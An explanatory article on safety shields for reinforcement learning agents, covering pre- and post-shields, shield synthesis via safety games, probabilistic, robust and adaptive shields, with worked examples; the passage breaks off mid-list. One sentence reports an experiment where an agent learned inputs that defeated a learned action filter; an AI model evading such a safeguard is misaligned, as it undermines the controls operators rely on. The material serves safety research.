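# Safety shields in reinforcement learning and the objective of a shielded agent

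## How a learning agent and a shield interact

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Trial and error becomes dangerous when the agent controls a vehicle or a machine. A shield is a rule-based component, separate from the trained program, that stops the agent from executing actions that are unsafe in its current state. Engineers can use a shield during training, during later use, or both. Since the agent learns from the consequences of its actions, a shield that changes those actions also changes what the agent learns from, which makes it harder to say what the trained agent is aiming at.

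### Learning from reward

A robot vacuum cleaner has to return to its charging dock across a landing with an open staircase. Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (here, the patch of floor the robot is on) and a set of actions (move north, east, south or west). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state once the robot acts. On a polished strip beside the stairs, for instance, a wheel occasionally slips sideways. A reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. Here, the designers might set a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

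The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the effect of discounting with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore slightly favours the shorter way to the dock. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

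Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, keeps a table of estimated action values with a row for every state and a column for every action. After each step from state s to state s′ it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the step size, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, γ = 0.9, a step size of 1 and a table full of zeros. In the first run, the agent happens to reach the end, and the entry for moving forward from the third cell becomes 1. Value then spreads back one cell per run, so the entry for the second cell becomes 0.9 in the second run and the entry for the first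 cell becomes 0.81 in the third.

The algorithm can only improve an entry if it gets data about that action in that state, so the agent has to explore. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. The proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values requires the agent to try every action in every state again and again, which for the vacuum cleaner includes driving down the stairs.

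Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table. The policy is usually a neural network. After each run, the algorithm works out, for each action the agent took, which small change to the network's parameters would have made that action more probable. It then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the return that followed, or in the opposite direction if the return was negative. Suppose the network has one adjustable score for "north" and one for "east", and currently gives each a probability of 50 percent. If the robot goes north and the return is 1, a single step of size 1 raises the probability of north to about 73 percent. A return of −1 would lower it to about 27 percent. Over many runs, the policy comes to favor actions that are followed by high returns. The update assumes that the action the policy chose is the action that produced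 the return.

### One time step with a shield

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Suppose the robot is on carpet at the top of the stairs, and moving east would send it down them. The shield's rules classify east as unsafe in this state and the other three moves as safe.

Before the agent chooses an action, a pre-shield looks up the current state and gives the agent a list of allowed actions, here north, south and west. In software the list is usually an action mask, a row of true-or-false entries, one per action. Suppose the network would give east a probability of 40 percent, north 30, west 20 and south 10. Applying the mask sets east to zero and rescales the rest, so north has 50 percent, west about 33 and south about 17. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, the robot carries it out, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The learning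 algorithm must be able to accept the mask as an input. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, formally defines a "pre-shield-ready" agent as a function that receives the allowed set along with its observations and puts all its probability inside that set. Several popular algorithms have versions that meet this definition, including proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method.

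A post-shield acts after the policy has chosen an action. The policy picks from all four moves and proposes east. The shield finds that east is unsafe in the current state and substitutes north. The robot goes north, and the environment returns the resulting state and reward. East is the proposed action, which the policy selected, and north is the executed action, which reached the environment. Each time the shield replaces a proposed action, it makes an intervention. If the policy had proposed west, the shield would have let it through unchanged. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a shielded policy, which must agree with the original policy wherever the original choice is allowed.

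The designer chooses the substitute action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), which presents a software library for building shields, lists a fixed safe action such as braking, the least risky action available, and the safe action with the highest Q-value. With the last option and a greedy agent, a post-shield executes the same action that the agent would have chosen under a pre-shield, because both select the allowed action with the highest Q-value. The two shields then differ only in what the learning algorithm records.

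Under a pre-shield, the proposed and executed actions are always the same. Under a post-shield, the policy may choose east and the shield may replace it with north, so the reward results from an action the policy didn't choose. The algorithm then needs a rule for assigning credit, and this rule strongly affects what the agent learns. Pranger and Könighofer note that post-shielding works with any learning algorithm but may bias the learning signal. The algorithm may also lack the information it needs to correct that bias. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a post-shield that can be added to an agent with no input indicating that a shield exists.

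### Blocking, penalising and constraining

The reward trains the policy but does not change the shield. In the standard design, engineers compute the shield once, before training, from a model of the environment and a safety specification (a formal statement of what must never happen). *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this specification is independent of the learning objective. If reward could adjust the shield's rules, a high-reward shortcut past the stairs would create pressure to relax them, and the shield would have to learn to prevent falls from falls that had already happened. Some newer shields do change during training. For example, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses data to update its estimates of how the environment behaves, but the reward still does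 not affect which actions count as safe.

A filter that is a trained network offers weaker protection. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

The older way to discourage dangerous behaviour is to penalise it in the reward. But the agent must fall down the stairs before it learns that falling is penalised, and even then other rewards can outweigh the penalty. In the example of the 15-step and 17-step routes, if the shorter route runs along the polished strip, it might carry a 0.5 percent chance of a fall that ends the run. With a penalty of 1 for falling, the shorter route would still have the higher expected return, at about 0.85 against 0.84. The penalty would have to be nearly three times the reward for docking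 to give the longer route the higher return, and the designers could only work that out if they already knew the risk of a fall.

Constrained optimisation tracks danger as a cost separate from the reward. The algorithm maximises expected return subject to a limit on expected cost, such as one fall per thousand runs, so the designers don't have to decide how much reward a fall should subtract. But the limit applies to an average over runs, so the agent can still fall down the stairs in any single run. Most such algorithms can also exceed the limit while they are still learning.

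Blocking acts on individual actions as they are about to be executed, starting from the first step of training. Unlike penalties and constraints, it needs a usable model of the environment, and its guarantees are only as good as that model. A penalty or cost limit is part of what training optimises, so a successful policy learns to avoid the stairs by itself. With a shield alone, the policy may never learn this, and knowledge of the danger can remain only in the shield. Designers can combine the methods, for example by having the shield subtract reward whenever it intervenes.

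### Where shields come from

The idea of a supervisor that can only forbid predates its use in machine learning. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied systems that generate sequences of events, such as a production line. Their supervisor can disable some events but not others. It should keep the system within the legal sequences while permitting as many of them as possible. Könighofer and colleagues see shielding as an instance of this scheme, with the shield as the supervisor and the learning agent as the controller beneath it.

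Researchers in computer security and software engineering developed runtime enforcement in parallel, which corrects a program as it runs instead of proving in advance that it is correct. Schneider proposed halting a program at its first violation. Ligatti and colleagues proposed suppressing or inserting actions, and Falcone and colleagues proposed delaying actions until they are known to be safe. None of these methods suits a reactive system, such as a hardware controller, that must produce an output at every time step without pausing or waiting to see what comes next.

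*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed that gap and gave the shield its name. The motivation was that many hardware designs are too complex to verify in full, but only a few of their properties are critical to safety. One example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. Both roads must never have green at once, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield that always showed red on both roads would satisfy these rules, but no traffic could pass. *Shield Synthesis* therefore requires minimum interference as well as correctness, so the shield changes the controller's output only when it must, and as little as possible.

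Alshiekh and colleagues then put a learning agent where the complex hardware design had been. They described both placements, which they called "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding, and kept the two requirements. They also stressed that a shield has to plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so an action can be unsafe even if the harm comes many steps later. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method based on a theorem prover. The move to learning added feedback, because a learning agent's next policy depends on what happened after the last correction, whereas a traffic light controller stays the same however often a shield corrects it.

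### Three meanings of "the agent's objective"

When people talk about a trained agent's "objective", they can mean any of three things. The specified reward is the function the designers wrote, which gives 1 for the dock and 0 otherwise. The training objective is the quantity the learning algorithm actually trains the policy to maximise. The inferred goal is what an observer attributes to the agent after watching it behave. Inverse reinforcement learning calculates such a goal by estimating a reward function for which the observed behaviour would be optimal.

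Without a shield, people can often ignore the differences between these meanings. The policy's chosen actions are the ones carried out, the algorithm scores them with the specified reward, and the observer sees the same actions. Langlois and Everitt compare several mathematical criteria that reinforcement learning algorithms use to define a good policy. The criteria are equivalent in an ordinary MDP. Once something can alter actions between the policy and the environment, they are no longer equivalent, and algorithms given the same reward can learn different policies.

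Suppose the robot at the top of the stairs proposes east in every run, a post-shield substitutes north every time, and the robot reaches the dock. The designers' reward function has not changed, but the effect on the policy depends on the learning algorithm. One algorithm may credit the successful run to "east" and make that proposal more likely, while another credits "north". A third adds a penalty for each intervention, and so trains the policy on something that the designers' reward function does not include. A pre-shield removes the question of credit, but the agent then never goes east, so training has no data from which to learn the value that the reward function assigns to going east. In all of these cases, an observer sees a robot that keeps clear of the stairs and may well conclude that avoiding them is part of its goal. Under the post-shield, a log of the proposed actions would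 be evidence against that conclusion.

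## Computing a shield from a known model

An algorithm takes a safety specification and a model of the environment, then works backward from the forbidden states to find every state from which the agent might no longer be able to avoid them. The shield blocks any action that could lead to one of those states. Alshiekh and colleagues carried out the whole procedure for a hot water tank, an example small enough to make each stage easy to follow.

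### From a written rule to an automaton

The tank holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes a valve on the inflow pipe, aiming to save energy. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second regardless of the valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

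Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule about the water level is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

and the rule about closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. A matching formula covers opening.

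All of these are safety properties, which means that any run that breaks one does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it. A deadline such as "the drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, because the run has failed if the drone hasn't reached its target when the 30 minutes are up. According to Alechina and Logan's university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a formula expresses a safety property if G and X are its only temporal operators and "not" applies only to basic statements such as "the valve is open".

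A standard algorithm translates the formula into a safety automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the run one step at a time. For the valve rules, the automaton has to record the current setting and how recently it changed. If a step breaks a rule, the automaton moves to an error state. The translation thus turns a rule about sequences of events into a rule about single states, namely that the automaton must never enter the error state. As Alechina and Logan point out, the size of the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so the method suits short rules like the ones for the tank.

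### A cautious model of the environment

The model of the environment can be much simpler than the full MDP. It can leave out the rewards, the probabilities and every feature that doesn't affect safety, such as the water temperature. But it must be conservative, meaning that it allows every sequence of events that can happen in reality. It may also allow sequences that never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues call such a model an abstraction. Theirs tracks the water level and lets it change by any amount within the limits on inflow and outflow. It leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent has to learn.

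A loose abstraction is easier to build than a precise one, because the engineers only need to know the limits of the environment's behavior. However, it makes the shield stricter, because the shield must also guard against events that never occur.

The next step is to pair the states of the abstraction with those of the safety automaton, so that a single state records both the water level and the valve's recent history. The resulting product for the tank has 602 states. One represents every violation of the rules, and another represents every observation that the abstraction had ruled out. Alshiekh and colleagues class the second state as safe, reasoning that a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. The shield therefore allows every action once something happens that the model excludes. Alechina and Logan call this classification debatable.

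### Solving the safety game

The algorithm treats the product as a two-player game between the agent and the environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with any event that the abstraction permits. The agent wins if the run never reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent lets the algorithm check every possible response, and doesn't require assuming that the environment is hostile.

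A state is dangerous if some sequence of responses leads to a violation no matter what the agent does. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The algorithm finds the dangerous states as follows:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one response that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

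If U is the set of unsafe states and Dᵢ is the set after i passes, then

D₀ = U

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a there is a response e with next(s, a, e) ∈ Dᵢ}

The winning region W contains every state outside the final set. Each state in W has at least one action that keeps the agent in W whatever the response, since otherwise step 2 would have removed it. The shield allows exactly these actions. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

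In the example of the car heading for a cliff, the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate at each step, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, up to a top speed of 3. It then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. If it has no cells left, it has fallen.

The first pass adds three states to the unsafe ones: speed 2 with 1 cell left, and speed 3 with 1 or 2 cells left. Even braking takes the car over the edge from these states. The second pass adds speed 3 with 3 cells left, because braking there brings the car to speed 2 with 1 cell left, which is already in the set. The third pass adds nothing. At speed 3 with 4 cells left, the car can brake to speed 2 with 2 cells left, then to speed 1 with 1 cell left, and then stop.

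So at speed 3 with 3 cells left a fall is unavoidable, although the car is still on the road. With 4 left the shield allows only braking, because holding speed 3 would leave a single cell. The whole shield fits in a small table:

| Speed the car wants to move at | Cells it must have left before moving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 |

Now suppose the road is icy, and whenever the car moves it may slide one cell further. The algorithm must allow for a slide at every step, however rare slides are. At speed 3 the car now needs 6 cells to be sure of stopping, and it may keep that speed only if at least 10 cells remain.

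The shield for the water tank contains similar margins, which the engineers did not write into the specification. It does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time, up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none flow out, which would bring the tank from 93 litres to 99. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because a closed valve must also stay closed for three seconds, while up to 3 litres drain away.

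### Minimal interference

In a safety game, minimal interference means that the shield may block an action only if allowing it could make a violation unavoidable.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their construction satisfies this requirement. For any action the shield blocks, they describe an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which taking the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would be unsafe in that environment, so no shield for the same abstraction can allow more and still be safe in every environment that fits it.

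The proof measures interference against the abstraction, not the real world. On a dry road, the shield computed for ice still forces a car at speed 3 to brake with 7, 8 or 9 cells left, even though the car could safely hold its speed. The shield meets the definition despite these unnecessary interventions. Making it more permissive requires a more precise model.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that there is always a single most permissive way to enforce a safety property. Other requirements lack this feature. If two shields are both safe, a shield that allows every action either of them allows is also safe, because each permitted action still leads to a state from which one of the two can keep the agent safe. Designers therefore don't have to choose between rival sets of permitted actions.

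### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that guards against every possible event can leave the agent with no allowed actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors that occasionally fail. A model without failures understates the risk, but if the shield must guard against a failure at every step, there may be no safe action. A probabilistic shield instead uses the transition probabilities of the MDP and allows actions whose risk is low enough.

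Let xₕ(s) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps, starting from state s. "Smallest achievable" means that the agent takes the safest action at every step. For an unsafe state the value is always 1. For every other state,

x₀(s) = 0

xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) xₕ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of a particular action a is the same sum without the minimum. This is a dynamic program, a calculation that solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones. It fills in the values for zero steps, uses them to get the values for one step, and so on up to h. The time it needs grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

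On the icy road, suppose the car slides with probability 0.1 each time it moves. At speed 2 with 2 cells left, the car stops in time if it brakes and does not slide, so the risk is 0.1. At speed 2 with 1 cell left, a fall is certain. If the car brakes at speed 3 with 4 cells left, it ends up at speed 2 with 2 cells left if it doesn't slide and with 1 cell left if it does. Its risk is therefore

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

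With 5 cells left the risk is 0.01, and with 6 it is zero. If the designers set a risk threshold of 0.05, the shield allows the car to hold speed 3 with 8 cells left, at a risk of 0.028, whereas the shield with an absolute guarantee required 10 cells.

A shield's strictness depends on its horizon as well as its threshold. Over an unlimited time, an event with a small probability at every step is almost certain to happen, so a shield with no horizon would be nearly as strict as one that assumes the worst. Designers therefore choose a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery. If the horizon is too short, the shield misses dangers just beyond it. With a horizon of one step, for example, the shield would let the car hold speed 3 with 6 cells left because the car can't fall during that step, even though it is then certain to fall soon afterwards.

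A fixed limit on risk is an absolute threshold, and it can leave the agent with no allowed action. At speed 3 with 4 cells left, even braking carries a risk of 0.19, which is above 0.05. The shield then needs a fallback, usually the safest action available. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem with a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one in the same state. Their shield allows an action if

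δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest action passes, and with δ = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck.

But a relative threshold sets no upper limit on risk. If every action is certain to lead to a fall, the rule allows all of them. It can also be stricter than an absolute threshold. When some action carries no risk, the right-hand side is zero, and the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, for any δ above 0. With 8 cells left, the shield would no longer let the car hold speed 3, because braking carries no risk.

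### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that chooses at each step between a harmless action A and an action B with a 0.1 risk of disaster. The specification caps the probability of disaster within four steps at 0.1, so the agent may take B only once in those steps.

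The shield checks whether the agent could still keep the risk within 0.1 after taking B, provided it chose A from then on. The answer is yes at the first step. It is also yes at the second, third and fourth steps, because each calculation starts from the current state and leaves out the risks the agent has already run. An agent that gets more reward from B may take it all four times, with a total risk of

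1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

which is more than three times the limit.

The shield could ban B, but where every action carries some risk, the same rule would ban everything, even if safe ways of behaving exist. It could also keep track of past risks and allow B only once. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that such shields are hard to compute and that they block actions because of earlier risks that led to no harm. The paper instead checks each action separately and accepts that a run may exceed the limit.

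Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce a limit p on the probability of a violation over the whole run. They add to each state a risk budget q, the highest probability of a future violation that the agent may still incur. The budget starts at p. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive a budget below the smallest risk achievable from it, which is 1 for an unsafe state.

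With p = 0.1, taking B requires

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.1

where q′ is the budget if the agent survives. The only solution is q′ = 0, so the agent can take B once and then has to choose A. With p = 0.2, surviving the first B leaves a budget of about 0.11, and surviving the second leaves about 0.012. That is too little for a third B, although the agent may still choose B with a probability of about 12 percent, because the method also allows random mixtures of two actions. The total risk then comes to exactly 0.2.

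The limit holds because the expected budget never rises during a run, and the budget in an unsafe state is always 1. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state therefore can't exceed the budget at the start. This is true of any policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget, including one early in training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the minimal risks are exact, the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the limit in the original one.

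Exact values are often too slow to compute. The usual approximation, value iteration, starts from a risk of zero and works upward, so it underestimates the danger if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant called interval iteration, which also produces an upper bound on the risk, and they build the shield from that bound. Their largest test was a Pacman game with one ghost, where the safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins.

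The method has drawbacks. The budget enlarges both the state and action spaces, which can slow learning. If even the safest behaviour from the initial state carries a risk above p, no shield exists. The agent also loses budget for risks that did not lead to harm, which is unavoidable when a limit covers a whole run. Finally, the limit applies to each run separately, and training consists of many runs. In the Pacman game, p was 0.01 and training lasted 500,000 steps, equivalent to 500 full-length episodes, so the guarantee allows about five collisions with the ghost during training.

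### Computing in advance or during the run

Shields for small problems are quick to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues needed less than a second for the water tank and at most two seconds for their grid worlds and a simulated car. But every additional moving object multiplies the number of states, and an offline shield must be computed for all of them before the agent starts. Könighofer and colleagues cite work by Jansen and colleagues, who needed about six hours on a standard notebook for a game with four moving opponents and a horizon of only 10 steps. Even this was possible only because Jansen's group analysed one opponent at a time and combined the results during the game.

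An online shield analyses only the states that the agent is about to reach. Könighofer and colleagues built one for a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake through corridors and must keep it from hitting itself or the other snake. A snake has to choose a direction only at junctions. When the shielded snake enters a corridor, the shield starts building a small MDP of what could happen on the way to the next junction and for h steps after it. This MDP includes every route the other snake might take, with probabilities from a model of its behaviour. The shield has normally worked out the risk of each exit by the time the shielded snake arrives. If the other snake turns in the meantime, the shield can discard the routes that snake didn't take and reuse most of the calculation.

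In 200 computations for each setting, computing the shield always took less than a second for horizons up to 17. A horizon of 20 took about three seconds in the worst case, and horizons close to 30 took more than ten seconds on average. The time grows exponentially with the horizon but hardly at all with the length of the snakes, even though longer snakes greatly increase the number of possible positions.

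The six hours produced a complete table for a different game, so they aren't directly comparable with these times. One second covers a single decision, and the shield has to repeat the computation at every junction. Because online computation handles one decision at a time, it can work in environments whose full table would be too large to compute or store.

The approach depends on having time between decisions. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long a computation can take, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for a late answer. A warehouse robot, for example, can stop at a junction. An offline table is the better choice for a car approaching a cliff, because the car can't postpone its decision.

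### Rules that change during a run

A standard shield enforces one fixed specification. But a robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers new obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a rule about where the robot must not go. Recomputing the shield after each discovery takes time, and there are too many possible arrangements of obstacles to prepare a shield for each in advance. In Corsi and colleagues' example, the robot sees a square of 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements.

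The dynamic shield of Corsi and colleagues prepares one small shield for each cell in advance, 400 in total. When the robot sees obstacles in certain cells, it takes the shields for those cells and allows only the actions that all of them allow. However, rules that are harmless separately can conflict. In the car example, a shield against falling might allow only braking while a shield against being hit from behind allows only holding speed. The car then has no allowed action, so it must never get into that state. The dynamic shield therefore runs the backward computation again, but only over the remaining actions, which makes it faster. Corsi and colleagues prove that this produces the same shield as computing one from scratch for the combined rules.

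The preparation took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the space was divided. During the run, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield. This is still slow for a robot whose motion is simulated in steps of 0.1 seconds. A real robot would have to move more slowly or compute faster.

An obstacle may also come into view too late for the robot to avoid it. Corsi and colleagues handle this by treating everything beyond the robot's field of view as a wall, so the current shield can keep the robot safe inside the area it has already seen. If a newly discovered obstacle leaves the new shield with no safe action, the robot continues to follow the old shield until the new one can take over. The proof that this works assumes obstacles don't move. In simulations, the robot also sometimes got stuck,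 which the safety rules don't forbid.

### Requirements that something must eventually happen

A requirement that the robot make progress, such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No finite run violates this requirement, because however long the drone has been circling, it might still arrive later. The backward computation therefore has no set of unsafe states to start from.

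A shield can still block actions that would make success impossible, such as using up the battery far from the destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is sometimes enough, as with an ε-greedy agent, which occasionally acts at random and so will eventually try every action the shield allows. Without such an assumption, the shield must eventually force the agent to act, and doing so may be premature at any time, because the agent might have reached the destination by itself.

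Liveness properties also lack a single most permissive shield. For example, a robot in a corridor with a charger at each end will reach a charger if it always goes left or always goes right. But a shield that allowed both directions at every step would let the robot go back and forth in the middle forever.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) extends shielding to omega-regular properties, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes both safety and liveness. Its algorithm computes three kinds of instruction rather than a list of allowed actions for each state. The agent must never take some actions and must eventually stop taking others. It must also keep choosing from certain groups of actions for as long as it keeps returning to the states where they are available. The algorithm requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

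During the run, the shield gradually adjusts the policy's probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the robot a 5 percent probability of turning toward the charger each time it reaches a certain junction. The shield counts how many times in a row the robot has passed without turning, multiplies the count by a parameter γ, and adds the result to the weight of turning. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, after ten missed turns the weight of turning is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 and the weight of going straight on is still 0.95, so the robot turns with a probability of about 53 percent. If the robot still doesn't turn, the probability of going straight on eventually falls below a set threshold, and the shield reduces it to zero, so the robot has to turn. Operators can change γ during the run, for instance by raising it when the battery is low.

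Anand and colleagues prove that this enforces the requirement for any γ above zero. They also prove that with small enough settings, the shield barely changes the probability of any run of a given length that could still satisfy the requirement. A shield can therefore guarantee that something eventually happens and still have almost no visible effect for as long as anyone watches. If the timing matters, engineers can replace the liveness property with a deadline, which is a safety property that an ordinary shield can enforce. But the model must then include a clock, and a 30-minute deadline with one-second steps can multiply the number of states by 1,800.

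The method does make changes during a run easier. Operators can add a new requirement by combining its instructions with the existing ones, and if a motor fails, the shield can mark the affected actions as unavailable. Liveness is still less settled than safety. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), lists it among the field's research questions.

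### What the proof covers

A shield with an absolute guarantee provably prevents every violation of the specification if the abstraction includes everything that can happen, the run starts in the winning region, and the shield receives correct information about the current state. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so it applies equally to an untrained network, a fully trained one, and one that picks the most dangerous action at every opportunity. Engineers can therefore shield a network that is far too large to verify.

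Each condition can fail in practice. The shield may prevent the car from entering any state labelled "collision", but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that it can't ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly. If an unmodelled event puts the agent outside the winning region, the theorem no longer applies, and the designers need a fallback such as braking or landing. The theorem also takes the specification as given. A car that obeys the rule about the cliff may still hit a pedestrian if no rule covers pedestrians.

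A probabilistic shield's guarantee depends on the exact probabilities as well as on which events are possible. For the icy road, an engineer who wants an absolute guarantee only has to know that the car can slide, while one who accepts a risk of 0.05 has to know how often it slides, which is harder to establish.

The theorem applies to executed actions and places no condition on what the policy proposes. The proof that the car will not go over the cliff holds whether its policy brakes in good time or proposes to accelerate at every step until a post-shield intervenes.

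## Shields when the model is incomplete or wrong

A shield's proof covers only what its model contains, so the main objection to shielding is that the model may leave out the dangerous event. Four faults can cause this. On the icy road, the transition probabilities may be wrong, so that the car slides more often than the engineers estimated. Part of the state may be hidden, such as whether the next stretch is icy. The sensors may misread the state and report 9 cells to the cliff when there are 7. Or the specification may omit a harm, such as hitting a pedestrian. Researchers have ways to handle the first three, but each one restricts the agent more or weakens the guarantee. A better model doesn't help with the fourth, because the proof checks only the rules in the specification.

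### Guarding against a range of probabilities

The probabilistic shield for the icy road let the car hold speed 3 with 8 cells left, because the risk of 0.028 was below the threshold of 0.05. This risk is correct only if the car slides on 10 percent of its moves. If it really slides on 20 percent, the risk is 0.104, but the shield still allows the action.

A robust shield replaces each estimated probability with an interval and plans for the worst value in it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calculates the intervals from samples with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to find a range that contains an unknown probability with a chosen confidence. If the car slid on 10 of 100 test moves, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176. At 0.176, the risk of holding speed 3 with 8 cells left is about 0.082, so the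 shield blocks it. If the car slid on 100 of 1,000 moves, the upper end is only 0.120 and the risk is about 0.040, so the shield allows it. A model with many transitions needs wider intervals than these, because every interval must contain its true probability at once.

The rest of the method extends the risk budget from the previous section. The agent still assigns a budget to each possible next state, but the average of these budgets must now stay within the current budget q for every set of probabilities P that the intervals allow:

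max over P of Σ P(s′) q(s′) ≤ q

In the earlier example, action B led to disaster with probability 0.1, and a budget of 0.1 was just enough to take it once. If the engineers know only that the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the agent has to assume it is 0.15. It may then choose B with probability at most two thirds, and must otherwise choose the harmless action A.

The guarantee involves two probabilities. The first is the confidence, say 95 percent, that the intervals computed from the sampled data contain the true values. The second is the limit on the risk of a violation, and every policy the shield allows stays below it if the intervals do contain the true values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, the shield gives up little reward compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole range of models.

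However, samples alone cannot show that an event is impossible. A car that has never slid in 1,000 moves may still slide once in 10,000. The method therefore has to assume either that the engineers know which transitions can happen or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01, 368 moves without a slide are enough to rule out slides at 95 percent confidence. Some knowledge of what can happen has to come from outside the data, so the reply answers the objection about wrong probabilities but not the one about missing events.

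The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. A shield built from simple estimates often broke the safety limit with small or moderate numbers of samples, even though its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the limit. Their agents earned less when samples were few, but came close to the reward earned under a shield with the true probabilities as the samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left such wide intervals that no robust shield could meet the limit, so training couldn't begin. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to detect a small violation rate, so the theorem is stronger evidence of safety than the experiment.

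### Updating the shield during training

Robust shielding needs a simulator in which the agent can try dangerous actions harmlessly. Without one, the data must come from the agent's own training, where each mistake counts. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. It works in a loop:

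1. Calculate an interval for each transition probability from the transitions observed so far.
2. Compute a shield from the intervals.
3. Train the agent for 1,000 episodes with this shield and record every transition.
4. Return to step 1.

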